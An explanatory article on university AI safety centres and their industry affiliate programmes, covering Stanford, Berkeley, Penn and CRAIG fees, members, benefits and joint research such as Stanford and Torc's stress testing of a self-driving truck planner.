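# University AI safety centres and their industry affiliate programmes

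## What are university AI safety centres and industry affiliate programmes?

An AI safety centre is a university unit whose stated purpose is research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe or trustworthy. Some centres run an industry affiliate programme, in which companies, called members, each pay the centre an annual fee for a published set of benefits, mostly contact with its professors and students.

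Stanford University has both a centre and an affiliate programme. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Executive Overview* (2026), a prospectus for companies that might join, describes a unit in the School of Engineering with three co-directors, at least 16 affiliated professors, eight postdoctoral and visiting scholars and more than 30 graduate students. In October 2026 the centre's *Our People* page listed 18 affiliated professors, ten postdocs and fellows, and 39 graduate students. They work on self-driving cars, aircraft, surgical robots and foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, among other subjects. The centre's *Industry Affiliates Program* page offers annual memberships for $50,000 to $300,000. Members include Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks.

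### What the centres study

The oldest strand of the Stanford work is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that does this for neural networks. *Progress Toward Safe and Reliable AI* (2019), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), describes the test case, a network that advises a drone how to turn to avoid hitting another drone.

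Reluplex turns the network into a set of arithmetic constraints, adds the assumption that the network gives wrong advice somewhere in a stated range of situations, and searches for a situation that satisfies them all. Any such situation is a counterexample. If the tool shows that none exists, it has proved that the advice is right throughout the range, including in situations nobody thought to simulate. The researchers first proved, in an hour and a half, that the network always advises a strong right turn when the other drone approaches from the left. They then tried a harder case, in which the drones fly at different altitudes and the network, having already advised a weak left turn, should advise either holding course or a weak left. After 11 hours the tool found a situation in which the network advised something else, and a later network corrected the fault.

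A proof like this needs a network small enough to search and an exact definition of failure. The drone network had eight layers and 300 nodes, far fewer than a language model. Failure is also hard to define exactly for a system that talks. Mykel Kochenderfer, one of the centre's co-directors, said in the Stanford HAI interview *The Evolution of Safety* (2025) that safety in aviation has a physical definition: metal should not hit metal. No physical definition distinguishes a request a chatbot should answer, such as why striking a knife against flint makes a spark, from one it should not, such as how to make a bomb in detail.

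When Kochenderfer's group cannot prove that a system is safe, it tests the system in simulation. It runs the system through many situations, collects and classifies the failures, and estimates their probability. Failures in a decent system are rare, so most of the computing goes to runs without any, and the group uses other AI models to steer the search towards situations where failures are more likely. Kochenderfer said simulation helps to build a case that a system is safe. He cautioned that a simulation that is too crude can badly misjudge the risk, and that no number of runs guarantees that the testers have missed nothing. He called the validation of language models a major focus of the group's research.

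It is harder to judge how far the centre as a whole has moved in that direction. In 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety gave companies a prospectus with three headings (formal techniques, learning and control, transparency) and none for foundation models. The 2026 prospectus has a heading for them, but in September 2026 the centre's public home page listed five research areas, none of them foundation models. On the staff page, four of the 39 graduate students give language models or alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what people intend) as their topic, and two more work on foundation models inside robots and other autonomous machines. Four work on navigation on the Moon. One-line descriptions go out of date, so the count is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the centre still works largely on machines that move.

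The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, studies how a machine could come to have the right goals. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016), Open Philanthropy's account of the grant it made to help launch the centre, lists likely research topics. They include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people value from what they do, and how to handle terms such as "health" that nobody can fully define.

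The University of Pennsylvania's ASSET Center (AI-enabled Systems: Safe, Explainable and Trustworthy) calls its field "trustworthy AI". Its *Industry Affiliates* page describes a weekly seminar, an annual industry day and projects in which companies work with students at every level, from undergraduate theses to doctorates.

The Center on Responsible AI and Governance (CRAIG) is a joint centre of Ohio State, Baylor, Northeastern and Rutgers universities. Its technical work covers privacy, explanation and the auditing of AI systems. The *Center on Responsible AI and Governance* page gives equal space to law, ethics and management, including how good governance practices affect a company's business value.

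*Science of Safe AI* (2025) divides the technical field into four research communities. Human–AI interaction researchers study what guarantees people need before they can trust a system. Machine learning theorists design new learning algorithms, foundation-model researchers build safety objectives and defences into the models themselves, and formal methods researchers write tools to check the resulting systems. Stanford has researchers in all four and is especially strong in formal methods. Much of CRAIG's work, namely its law and management research, falls outside all four. This range matters when judging whether these partnerships make companies' AI safer, because a truck company and a chatbot company can both join an "AI safety" centre and share almost no research questions.

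### Four ways for company money to reach a university

Suppose a truck maker finds that its perception software, which turns camera and radar signals into a list of objects on the road, sometimes misses a trailer parked on the hard shoulder at dusk. The company wants academic help and has four ways to pay for it.

The truck maker could make a gift, which is money with no contract for work in return. It might give the money to a professor who studies how vision systems fail in bad light. It could say what interests it, but it could not require anyone to look at its trailers.

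The truck maker could instead join an affiliate programme. Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs* page, which covers more than 70 such programmes across the university, says they let several companies and professors explore broad topics together. Members can attend workshops, meet students they may want to hire, and send a visiting scholar, an employee who works for a time in a university research group. They get no statement of work, deliverables or rights to intellectual property. So the truck maker's engineer would go to the annual meeting, raise the general problem of stationary objects in poor light, and find out who is working on it. The engineer would have to do this without sharing the company's crash logs, since Stanford University's *Industrial Affiliate Programs FAQs* say members should not share confidential information with a programme.

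If the company wants somebody to work on its own software, it needs sponsored research, a contract in which one funder pays for a defined project. The contract is typically between one company and one professor's laboratory, with a statement of work, a budget and an end date. The truck maker could ask for a method for finding the conditions in which its own detector misses a parked trailer, with a first version due in a year. It would typically also get an option to license what the laboratory invents.

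The last route is to share the funding with other companies. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, supports industry–university cooperative research centres (IUCRCs), such as CRAIG, whose members pool their fees and vote on projects through an industry advisory board. The research is pre-competitive, meaning general enough for rival companies to fund and share. The truck maker would have to persuade the other members, some of them perhaps its competitors, to fund research on roadside objects at dusk. At CRAIG in particular, it would do better to propose something less tied to trucks, such as a procedure for auditing perception systems in general.

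| Route | Who pays | Work plan | Intellectual property | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | One donor | None | Nothing for the donor | The researchers decide |
| Affiliate membership | Several companies, each with an annual fee | None at Stanford | Nothing at Stanford; elsewhere members often get a non-exclusive licence | Open to everyone at Stanford; some programmes elsewhere show members the research before publication |
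| Sponsored research | Usually one company | Statement of work, budget and end date | Usually an option to license the results | The contract sets the terms |
| IUCRC | Several members, with support from the NSF | Members vote on projects | The membership agreement sets the terms | The membership agreement sets the terms |

The entries for programmes outside Stanford come from the *Corporate Affiliate Programs Guide* published by UIDP, an association of universities and companies that work together on research. The guide shows that programmes in the second row can vary widely. Some mainly arrange contact through an industry day and recruiting events, and may have 10 to 100 members. Others pool most of their fees to pay for research, usually have 10 to 30 members, and often have an advisory board that helps to set priorities. Programmes that pool fees this way are like IUCRCs in most respects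 but lack the federal backing. UIDP also separates programmes funded by gifts, which may require only a letter from the company, from those funded under contracts with clauses on benefits and intellectual property.

A gift and a membership therefore differ little, and Stanford takes the same percentage of both as an infrastructure charge to cover overheads. The rate is 8 per cent, or 13 per cent in the School of Medicine. A company that sponsors research instead pays the project's full indirect costs.

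Penn's ASSET Center blurs the categories in another way, by offering several arrangements on one page. A company can pay a yearly membership fee, make an unrestricted gift, or fund a doctoral student for a year, typically for $100,000. If it funds a student, it can choose from short proposals written by professors or propose its own problem, in which case the centre looks for someone who wants to work on it. Funding a student gives a company more say over the topic than a Stanford-style membership does, although the problem is supposed to be one that both sides care about. "Partnership with an AI safety centre" can mean any of these arrangements, so an announcement that uses only the word "partner" doesn't show whether the company has commissioned research or paid for access to seminars.

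### How the model reached AI safety

Universities were selling companies this kind of access long before AI safety centres existed. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started its Industrial Liaison Program in 1948. The programme covers the whole institute rather than one field, and its liaison officers learn what a member company needs and introduce it to the right people. According to UIDP, members account for about 40 per cent of MIT's corporate gifts and single-sponsor research. This does not show that membership increases funding, because companies that already spend heavily at MIT have the most reason to join.

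Stanford's computer scientists applied the idea to a single department with the Stanford Computer Forum in 1968, and the university adopted a general policy on affiliate programmes in 1982. Under the current rules, a programme needs approval from the university's contracts office and a dean before it opens, and again every year. It must publish its fees, its members and the professors who take part. When Stanford's AI safety researchers wanted company members, the university already had a standard agreement for companies to sign.

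The AI safety centres are about a decade old at most. CHAI started in 2016 with philanthropic funding, not membership fees. Open Philanthropy recommended its launch grant that August and noted that Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who was to lead the centre, would not have planned to announce one without substantial new funding.

Intel was sponsoring research at Stanford before the centre there existed. A researcher at Intel Labs, the company's research arm, wrote in *Proving that safety-critical neural networks do what they're supposed to* (2017) that the group there had begun sponsoring and working with the Reluplex team a few months earlier. The centre followed in 2018, although the evidence for the year is indirect. Coursalytics' *Mykel Kochenderfer*, a copy of his university profile, lists him as co-director from 2018, and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* gives the same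 year for the launch. The centre certainly existed by March 2019, when Stanford University named it as a partner of the new Institute for Human-Centered AI. CRAIG appears to be newer, since its page for companies still states that it "will be" the first IUCRC devoted to responsible AI.

An early, undated prospectus from the Stanford Center for AI Safety lists four professors, three of whom had worked on Reluplex. The 2024 version lists 15, including a lawyer and an infectious disease specialist. By October 2026 the centre had 21 co-directors and affiliated faculty, and the additions included a psychiatrist and a political philosopher. The wording of one paragraph in the prospectus, under the heading "Philosophy", has stayed the same throughout. It explains why the research matters, with examples from manufacturing, transportation, aerospace and healthcare.

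## Which companies join, how are they recruited and what do they pay?

In its 2020 guide, UIDP advises universities to start with companies they already know. The university studies similar programmes elsewhere, including their fees and members, and then holds a workshop with its best partners and strongest prospects. The companies comment on the proposed benefits and prices, and the university adjusts both, so the earliest members help set the terms for those who join later. If too few companies then seem willing to join, UIDP suggests changing the scope and fees again until more do.

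Stanford University's *Establishment of Industrial Affiliates and Related Membership-Supported Programs* (1982, last revised in 2019) requires professors who want to open an affiliate programme to submit a list of interested companies. A programme needs at least two active corporate members, and the university may close one that has fewer.

UIDP also advises the centre to check whether a prospect already deals with another part of the university. In December 2022, for example, AIwire (2022) reported that the consulting firm Accenture had become the first member of the corporate affiliate programme at Stanford HAI, the university's general AI institute. By early 2026 Accenture was also a member of the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the Stanford AI Lab. One membership may not have led to the next, but a company that has already paid Stanford knows the professors and has been through the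 paperwork.

### From the introductory call to the invoice

A company interested in the Stanford Center for AI Safety arranges a call with the centre's executive director, Kiana Jafari, to discuss how the company's needs fit the research. The company can also ask the centre for a portfolio of research that matches its uses of AI.

According to Stanford University's *Guidelines*, membership agreements are "largely not negotiable" and should be the same for every member of a programme. The university's contracts office signs the agreement for Stanford, and the dean of the relevant school signs to acknowledge it. Stanford requires the agreement partly because federal rules oblige universities to report much of their outside funding, including who paid, how much and for what period. The programme sends an invoice only after both sides have signed.

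Stanford University's *For Companies* page explains that a member is not a customer buying a product or service, so the terms of an ordinary purchase order don't fit. A company also can't reduce its fee by offering something other than cash. For example, a truck maker that offered driving data or engineers' time would still owe the full amount.

Membership is annual, although the Stanford centre asks companies to stay for three years so that research has steady funding. If the programme misses the 15 February deadline for its own annual renewal, it cannot deposit members' fees until the university approves the renewal.

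Some members leave every year, so UIDP treats recruitment as ongoing work. It recommends interviewing companies that leave and keeping several contacts at each member company, so that the membership doesn't end when one enthusiastic employee changes jobs.

### How Stanford's offer changed between 2024 and 2026

In 2024 the Stanford Center for AI Safety sold two kinds of membership. Associate members paid $100,000 a year. They got two research retreats a year, an invitation to the centre's Slack channel, seminar announcements and a book of student résumés. Core members paid $300,000, and the centre expected them to stay for at least three years. On top of the associate benefits, they got faculty visits to the company, a place for a visiting scholar, a part in defining a flagship research project and participation in the centre's Board of Advisors.

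By February 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety had three tiers: Supporter at $50,000, Associate at $150,000 and Strategic at $300,000. It still advertised those prices in August 2026.

The cheapest membership has halved in price but includes considerably less. Members at this level, called Supporters, can attend the annual summit and the centre's talks, watch online interviews, display their logo and get a discount on some executive courses. They get no recruiting access or arranged meetings with professors. Recruiting through the programme now costs at least $150,000, whereas $100,000 was enough in 2024.

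Core membership, the top tier, still costs $300,000 a year but no longer includes a visiting scholar. Sending one now costs another $75,000, which brings the total to $375,000 a year, a quarter more than in 2024. Associate members can now send a scholar too, for a total of $225,000. In 2024 only Core members could do this, although under an earlier, undated prospectus from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Associates could also do so for an additional fee.

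The published list also no longer includes the place on the Board of Advisors, the faculty visits, the retreats or the Slack channel, though the centre may still provide some of these informally. The place on the board is the most significant loss, because no other benefit gave a company a formal role in the centre's leadership. In 2026 the nearest equivalents are "engagement" with one research theme for Associates and two for Strategic members, and meetings with faculty that the centre arranges once or twice a year.

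Member benefits now include more publicity. The 2024 list had eight benefits, none of which made a company's membership visible. The 2026 list has 15, including four that do: a logo display, a spotlight at the summit, recognition during the summit's keynote, and research or a scholar supported in the company's name.

### What other programmes charge

Penn's ASSET Center charged $20,000 a year in August 2026, or $2,000 for an early-stage start-up. CRAIG's recruiting flyer from November 2025 listed full membership at $50,000 and associate membership, aimed at smaller companies, at $25,000 (CRAIG, 2025). Its prices were the same in the 2026–27 funding cycle. The *Affiliates Program* page of USC CAIS, a University of Southern California centre that works on AI for social good, lists three tiers but no prices.

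Stanford also has two more expensive programmes that cover AI in general. Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates* page listed a fee of $250,000 a year in August 2026, plus an optional $85,000 for a "token" that buys further engagement. Stanford HAI's *Founding Members Program* costs $5 million a year for three years. In a 2025 brochure, Stanford HAI offered each founding member a "wallet" of $1,155,000 a year, about 23 per cent of this fee, to spend on research and other activities across Stanford that match the company's priorities.

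| Programme | Field | Annual fee | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET Center | Trustworthy AI | $20,000; early-stage start-ups $2,000 | August 2026 |
| CRAIG | Responsible AI | $50,000 full; $25,000 associate | November 2025; unchanged for 2026–27 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | AI safety | $100,000 Associate; $300,000 Core | 2024 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | AI safety | $50,000 Supporter; $150,000 Associate; $300,000 Strategic; visiting scholar $75,000 extra | August 2026 |
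| Stanford AI Lab | General AI | $250,000; additional token $85,000 | August 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | General AI | $5 million, for three years | 2025 |

Running costs explain part of this range. In 2020 UIDP estimated that a small programme with one part-time employee needs $100,000 to $150,000 a year before it spends anything on research, and that a research-based programme needs $250,000 to more than $1 million. ASSET would need at least five companies paying $20,000 each to reach $100,000. CRAIG can charge little because the NSF pays for its administration.

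Stanford may be able to charge 15 times as much as Penn because its computer science programme is top-ranked and companies want to hire its students. Costs don't explain the difference. UIDP credits the same two advantages for the success of the Reality Lab, a virtual reality research centre at the University of Washington that had a few members paying high fees.

A higher fee doesn't necessarily pay for more safety research. At Penn, $100,000 typically supports a doctoral student for a year, while at Stanford in 2024 it bought the lower tier of membership, which wasn't tied to a particular student or project.

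### Who has joined

In February 2026 the Stanford Center for AI Safety listed three members. Accenture and Torc Robotics, which Daimler Truck owns, were Core members. NRI, probably the Japanese consulting and IT firm Nomura Research Institute, was an Associate. The centre had stopped selling Core membership by then, so Torc and Accenture presumably joined on the older terms. If all three paid the 2024 prices, the programme would bring in $700,000 a year before the university's infrastructure charge.

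The centre separately lists other sponsors, including four companies (Ford, Siemens, IBM and GE Global Research), two non-profit funders (the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy) and two federal agencies (the NSF and DARPA, the US defence research agency). The list has no amounts or dates, so some of this support may be old.

Three members is one more than Stanford's minimum and well below the 10 at which UIDP's typical range starts.

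CRAIG, which won its NSF award in 2025, has recruited more widely. CRAIG lists 11 members:

- Insurance: American Family Insurance and Nationwide
- Cars: Ford and Honda
- Medicines and medical supplies: Merck and Cardinal Health
- Technology: Cisco and Meta
- Manufacturing: Fortive and Worthington Steel
- Private aviation: NetJets

Four of them (Nationwide, Cardinal Health, Worthington Steel and NetJets) have their headquarters in or near Columbus, Ohio, the home of Ohio State, which leads the centre. This fits UIDP's advice to begin with companies the university knows. The membership has changed since the centre opened. Northeastern University's *Meet CRAIG, Northeastern's groundbreaking responsible AI center* named six early participants, and all but the financial company Bread Financial are still on the list.

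Few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, belong to either programme. CRAIG listed "frontier AI" among its founding members' sectors in its April 2026 call for research proposals, and Meta is the only company on its list that fits. None of the Stanford centre's named members is a frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to neither programme, although some AI developers pay for academic safety research in other ways.

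Frontier developers have been more willing to join Stanford's general AI programmes. Google and Amazon Web Services are founding members of Stanford HAI, along with IBM and the bank Wells Fargo, and Microsoft has given support in kind. HAI's display of their logos dates from 2021, so this list too may be out of date. In April 2026 Stanford AI Lab listed Google, Accenture, McKinsey, OtterAI, UST Global and Evernorth as members. By late August it listed only UST Global, an IT services company, and Evernorth, a health services company. The other four may have quit or may have been late to renew, since the lab counts a membership as renewed when the fee arrives.

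The Stanford safety centre also lists no aircraft makers as members, which is surprising given how much of its research concerns aircraft. Boeing appears in the prospectus only as a collaborator of one professor. But the list has only three members, so the absence of any one industry could easily be chance.

Most of the companies in the two safety programmes use AI in their products or operations and do not build general-purpose models. John Basl, a Northeastern philosopher involved with CRAIG, told the university's news service that companies have the infrastructure to comply with existing laws but not to go further. Cansu Canca, who directs Northeastern's Responsible AI Practice and is also involved with CRAIG, said companies that come to researchers are usually just starting on responsible AI and want fairly basic solutions. A frontier developer with its own safety researchers probably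 has less use for that kind of help. If membership makes AI safer, it is therefore more likely to do so in trucks and insurance decisions than in the most capable models.

### What the centres promise companies

The Stanford centre's prospectus lists reasons for companies to join, including influence on research, access to talent, readiness for regulation and brand positioning.

Companies that pay for a higher membership tier get more influence. A Supporter gets none, an Associate can engage with one research theme, and a Strategic member can engage with two and work with faculty to define flagship projects around its "most pressing AI safety challenges". CRAIG sells influence more explicitly, offering one vote on its industry advisory board for $25,000 and two for $50,000. Stanford's members have no such vote, and under university rules the faculty choose the research topics.

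Torc's case suggests what a company might hope to influence. The company joined in June 2025 and plans to sell self-driving trucks from 2027. In FleetOwner's *Torc joins Stanford to make autonomous trucks safer* (2025), Jerry Lopez, its senior director of safety assurance, described a problem with the trucks' perception models. The models learn from millions of images, but the trucks will still encounter things those images don't cover, such as a billboard with a picture of a stop sign. Stanford researchers are developing a method that uses a language model to compare images from the road with the training set and identify which road images are poorly represented there. Torc can then add similar images to the training set.

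Lopez's other problem is bad sensor data. Fog, dust or a blocked camera can give a false picture of the surroundings to the truck's path planner, the software that chooses its route through traffic. In adaptive stress testing, a technique that Mykel Kochenderfer helped to develop, engineers add disturbances like these in simulation and check whether the planner still finds a safe path. Both problems are close to what the Stanford centre already studies, so Torc could join for help with them without asking the centre to change direction. Lopez said every company building similar vehicles shares the problem of unfamiliar images.

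Access to students is a more familiar selling point, and UIDP says it is a key reason many companies join. The Stanford centre lets members recruit from more than 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, but only at the $150,000 tier or above. ASSET includes recruiting in its $20,000 fee. The difference in price matters less to a company that wants a specialist in, say, the formal verification of neural networks, because few universities train many of them.

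The argument about regulation is harder to assess because the prospectus claims that the centre's research "directly supports compliance with emerging AI regulations worldwide" but names no regulation and doesn't explain what a member would submit to a regulator. The claim has some basis, since FleetOwner reports that adaptive stress testing has informed the US Federal Aviation Administration's work on collision avoidance for commercial aircraft, so a regulator has found at least one of these methods useful. But the centre publishes its research, and a company can use a published testing method without being a member. Membership may help a company's engineers understand the method sooner or apply it better, but it doesn't certify that they have done either.

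The centre openly offers companies a reputational benefit, telling them that association with its research "signals your organization's commitment to responsible AI to regulators, customers, and the public". CRAIG also lists enhanced reputation as a benefit, and USC CAIS lets even its lowest-tier members name it as an academic partner in promotional material. Torc used the association in the press release announcing its membership, *The collaboration aims to advance autonomous trucking safety through cutting-edge AI research* (2025), in which its chief safety officer linked joining to the company's goal of giving customers highly reliable technology.

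A signal like this is informative to customers only if careful companies find it easier to send than careless ones. But under Stanford's rules, programmes should be open equally to every company that meets the obligations of membership, and the published obligations concern fees and agreements, not the safety of the company's products. A careless company with $50,000 can therefore display the same logo as a careful one. Careful companies may be more interested in joining, which would make membership somewhat informative, but a customer or regulator can't tell from the logo whether they are.

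Some of the other promises seem overstated given the centres' own figures. The Stanford prospectus advertises faculty with expertise in foundation models, including "former Anthropic researchers", but its faculty list identifies only one, Azalia Mirhoseini. It also offers the chance to exchange ideas with peers from leading technology companies, but the programme has only three named members, though they may also meet guests at the summit and seminars. CRAIG has more to offer a company that wants to learn from others, because it has 11 members and holds confidential sessions where they compare practices.

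CRAIG estimates that each dollar of dues yields $17 in research value, counting other members' dues, NSF money and university resources. A full member paying $50,000 would therefore get access to $850,000 worth of research. CRAIG lists four projects for 2026–27, and its call for proposals set awards at $50,000 to $75,000 each, with up to $100,000 for exceptional ones, so the four awards would total at most $400,000. More than half of the $850,000 must come from other sources, such as administration and university resources, and a company deciding whether to join may want to ask how CRAIG values them.

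## What does a member company get that the public does not?

The Stanford Center for AI Safety shares the results of member-funded research with the public and releases its software as open source. In 2024 it gave the MIT and BSD licences as examples, and both let anyone reuse the code, even in a commercial product. A company that has never paid Stanford can therefore use the same papers and code as a member that pays $300,000 a year.

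Members are mostly paying for contact with the researchers. Outsiders can get some of this contact free, but they have to arrange it themselves, and a busy professor may say no. A company that pays the fee but sends nobody gets little beyond the logo. UIDP advises companies that their gains depend on the time and staff they put in. It recommends that each member appoint a "champion", an employee who takes part in the programme and tells colleagues about events that might interest them.

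### Seminars, meetings and introductions

The Stanford Center for AI Safety holds an annual summit, a seminar series each quarter, and workshops on topics such as explainability, the study of why an AI system produces a particular output. It also runs online interviews, and companies in the top two tiers can suggest whom to interview. The ASSET Center at Penn also invites members to informal reading groups and campus visits.

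Talks are probably the benefit that non-members can most easily get elsewhere. A researcher who gives a talk has usually published the work or soon will, and some company-funded centres let anyone attend. The University of Washington's Reality Lab, for example, runs a weekly public lecture series, according to UIDP. The conversation around a talk is harder to get elsewhere. A member company's engineer can ask what the researchers tried that didn't work, which seldom gets into a paper, or whether a method that works on a drone would work on a truck.

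The arranged meetings with professors serve the same purpose. Anyone can write to a professor, and a company with an interesting problem may well get an answer, but for members the centre's staff choose suitable professors and set a date. Members don't necessarily learn anything secret. The Stanford AI Lab's general AI programme includes hosted visits, and the lab shares the presentations from those visits, along with any resulting data or findings, with all its members and the public.

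### Recruiting and mentoring students

Any company can advertise a job to Stanford graduates, but members can meet students earlier, often before they start looking for work, and see how they explain their research and answer questions. The Stanford Center for AI Safety presents its courses as a pipeline for recruiters. The courses range from an introduction to AI safety to one on validating safety-critical systems, which is close to what a safety team at a self-driving truck company does.

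Larger programmes can hold career fairs. UIDP notes that the Stanford Computer Forum's fairs need enough of the right students to attract companies and enough companies to attract students, which a new programme may struggle to achieve. A safety centre with three member companies and a few dozen graduate students can't offer much of a fair, so its members probably recruit through individual introductions.

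Penn's ASSET Center gives company staff a larger part in students' education. They can propose and mentor a final-year project by a team of two to four undergraduates, or a master's student's one-semester independent study. They can also take on summer interns and serve as external members of doctoral thesis committees. A committee member reads a student's work closely and questions the student about it, so the company sees in detail research that may not yet be public.

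ASSET describes these activities separately from membership and doesn't list a price for them, so non-members might be able to take part in some. Universities also appoint outside experts to thesis committees for their knowledge, so a company researcher with the right expertise could get a seat without paying.

### How co-authorship arises

Membership in the Stanford safety centre's programme gives a company's employees more opportunities to contribute to papers, which is how researchers become authors. The centre doesn't list co-authorship among the benefits of membership.

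At Stanford HAI, for example, an experienced researcher from a member company can visit and work on a professor's research under the professor's direction. A visitor who spends months on a study may contribute enough to be an author. An outsider can't easily get the same benefit from reading a paper or attending a seminar, because neither involves working beside the people who wrote the code.

Stanford HAI also pairs doctoral students with experts from member companies. The expert mentors the student on a research project, while a professor remains the student's adviser. If the expert helps design the study or interpret its results, all three may become co-authors.

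Company engineers can also write a paper with a university group without anyone having to relocate. The company provides a problem, and perhaps software or data, and its engineers help the researchers run the experiments. When it joined the safety centre, Torc said membership would let it "sponsor, collaborate in, and coauthor research".

Many companies write papers with academics anyway. Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 20,549 papers from two major AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. They classified 1,919, about 9 per cent, as collaborations between universities and companies, and found that academics led most of these. The share of papers that were collaborations rose from about 2018 to 2020 or 2021 and then fell.

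The count may overstate how often separate organisations work together. Yamauchi and Katsurai included every paper with at least one academic and one company affiliation, so a paper written solely by a professor with a second job at a company could count. Marco Pavone, for example, belongs to the Stanford safety centre and also works for Nvidia. The study didn't compare members of affiliate programmes with other companies, so it can't show whether joining one makes co-authorship more likely.

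### A programme built around joint projects

Joint research was the main purpose of the Open Research Commons at Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR), a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. The Commons is a general AI programme rather than a safety programme, with projects in areas such as robotics and computer vision. It started in 2019 with Facebook, Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing as partners.

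Facebook planned to start up to eight projects a year for five years (Facebook AI, 2019). Each needed a Berkeley student, the student's professor and a Facebook researcher. Jitendra Malik, who worked for both Berkeley and Facebook, called this arrangement a triangle. A committee of Facebook scientists would look for projects that could advance the student's research and have some practical effect. The company expected the teams to publish all their research and release the code.

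According to Fierce Electronics' *Partners Accelerate Deep Artificial Intelligence Research*, the Berkeley laboratory's new building would have space for more than a dozen professors and 120 students, and for an equal number of visitors from partner companies and other BAIR laboratories. Wave Computing would sit on an advisory board. Unlike Stanford's members, Berkeley's commercial partners would share the intellectual property from all the projects with the university.

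In return, companies could offer resources that a university may lack. Microsoft Research, another partner, supports doctoral students who work on the joint projects and provides computing through Azure, its cloud service. Facebook also offered unusual data. Because the Commons put a company researcher on every Facebook project, co-authorship was likely from the start. But the figures above were plans and don't show how many projects the partners completed.

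### What Stanford and Torc found

Torc offers the closest link between membership of an AI safety centre and a joint paper. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial truck's planner, presumably Torc's own, in simulation. Six of the nine authors worked at Stanford and three at Torc. They included Jerry Lopez of Torc, and Duncan Eddy, who directed the centre when Torc joined.

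The team simulated a vehicle cutting in front of the truck on a highway. To imitate an imperfect sensor, they shifted where the truck perceived the other vehicle at each step. The errors came from a bell curve centred on zero that widened with distance. Along the road, the standard deviation was 0.02*x* + 1, where *x* is the distance to the other vehicle, so at 50 metres it was 2 metres. Sideways errors were much smaller.

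The usual way to look for crashes is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a scenario many times with randomly drawn errors. Warner and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations over about 26 hours, and the truck never crashed. A simple driver model that academics often use crashed in 40.1 per cent of comparable tests. The commercial planner was clearly much better, but 2,000 runs without a crash are still consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true crash rate as high as about one in 670.

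The researchers then used two methods that search for crashes. In adaptive stress testing, a learning program chooses the errors. It receives one penalty for choosing improbable errors and another if the run ends without a crash. The second penalty is larger if the truck stayed far from the other vehicle. The penalties train the program to find probable errors that cause a crash. In the final evaluation, it made the truck crash in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs.

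The truck would not necessarily crash that often on a road, because the program was choosing harmful errors. Many of those errors were also very improbable under the team's own model. The crashes tended to resemble one another, since a program that finds one successful pattern gains little by searching for another.

The other method, diffusion-based failure sampling, uses the kind of model behind many image generators. It starts with random sequences of errors, keeps the 30 per cent that bring the truck closest to a collision, trains on those and repeats. It found only nine crashes in 300 runs, but they were more varied and much more probable. Based on the truck's maximum braking power, the researchers judged four of the nine unavoidable and attributed the other five to the planner.

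Engineers need more than a list of simulated crashes to know what to fix, so Warner and colleagues analysed 300 crashes from adaptive stress testing. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that reduces many measurements to a few shared patterns. The patterns fell into three groups. Errors in perceived distance along the road mattered more than sideways errors. When the team fed simplified versions of the patterns back into the simulator, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried.

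These results are useful to an engineer deciding which sensor errors to investigate, but they come from a narrow test. Most of the detailed results concern one kind of manoeuvre. The team chose a limit for sensor error instead of measuring real sensors, and it didn't test whether the simulated crashes would happen on a road. The probability calculation also treats errors at successive moments as independent. But fog might push a sensor's estimate in the same direction for several seconds, which would make some of the crash sequences more likely than calculated.

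The paper's acknowledgements thank Torc for support "through the Stanford Center for AI Safety", so membership and the research were connected. They don't specify whether the money was Torc's annual fee or an additional payment. Members can give the center extra money and ask that it go to a particular research area or professor, though the programme's director decides. Lopez was already describing adaptive stress testing to FleetOwner in the week after Torc announced its membership. Torc and the researchers might have been able to do the same study under a sponsored research contract, so the paper doesn't show that Torc needed to be a member.

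### What Stanford and Accenture found

*Responsible AI in the Global Context* (Reuel, Connolly and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper by Accenture and Stanford, studied companies' management of AI rather than a particular product. It surveyed 1,000 organisations about responsible AI in February and March 2024. Three authors worked at Stanford and four at Accenture. Two of them, Mykel Kochenderfer and Kiana Jafari, are now among the safety centre's leaders.

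An outside firm recruited senior executives at companies with annual revenue of roughly $500 million or more. The researchers used their answers to give each company two scores from 0 to 100. The organisational score measures areas such as governance, procurement and staff culture. The operational score measures how many safeguards the company has fully put into use, such as tests for bias or defences against attack. A safeguard the company is still introducing counts as zero.

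Reuel and colleagues concluded that companies had made significant progress but still had gaps between their plans and practice. The scores depend on executives' accounts of their own companies, which may be too favourable. For the operational score, the researchers also asked only about safeguards for the risks that an executive had identified as relevant. A company that recognised one risk and fully addressed it could therefore score 100, while a company that recognised seven and had half of the safeguards in place would score about 50. They also left out companies that neither identified AI risks nor expected regulation within five years, so the survey's average score may be higher than that of large companies in general.

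It isn't clear that membership led to this paper. Accenture was a member of the safety centre by February 2026, 16 months after the paper appeared, but it may have joined before or after the work began. It had also belonged to Stanford HAI's programme since December 2022, so the researchers could have met there or elsewhere.

The paper's Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse it with credit, so Accenture's consulting rivals can use the same scoring system with their clients.

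### Seeing results early

Torc expected its membership to give it access to Stanford's findings "as they happen". It joined in June 2025 and the truck paper came out in July 2026. Because Torc's engineers were working on the study, they could have seen some results up to a year before anyone outside the project. A member that only attends the summit will hear about some research before publication, but probably in much less detail.

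The Stanford safety centre doesn't list early access among its benefits, but the ASSET Center promises members early exposure to results through direct contact with researchers. This head start may be short in AI, where researchers often post papers online as soon as they finish them.

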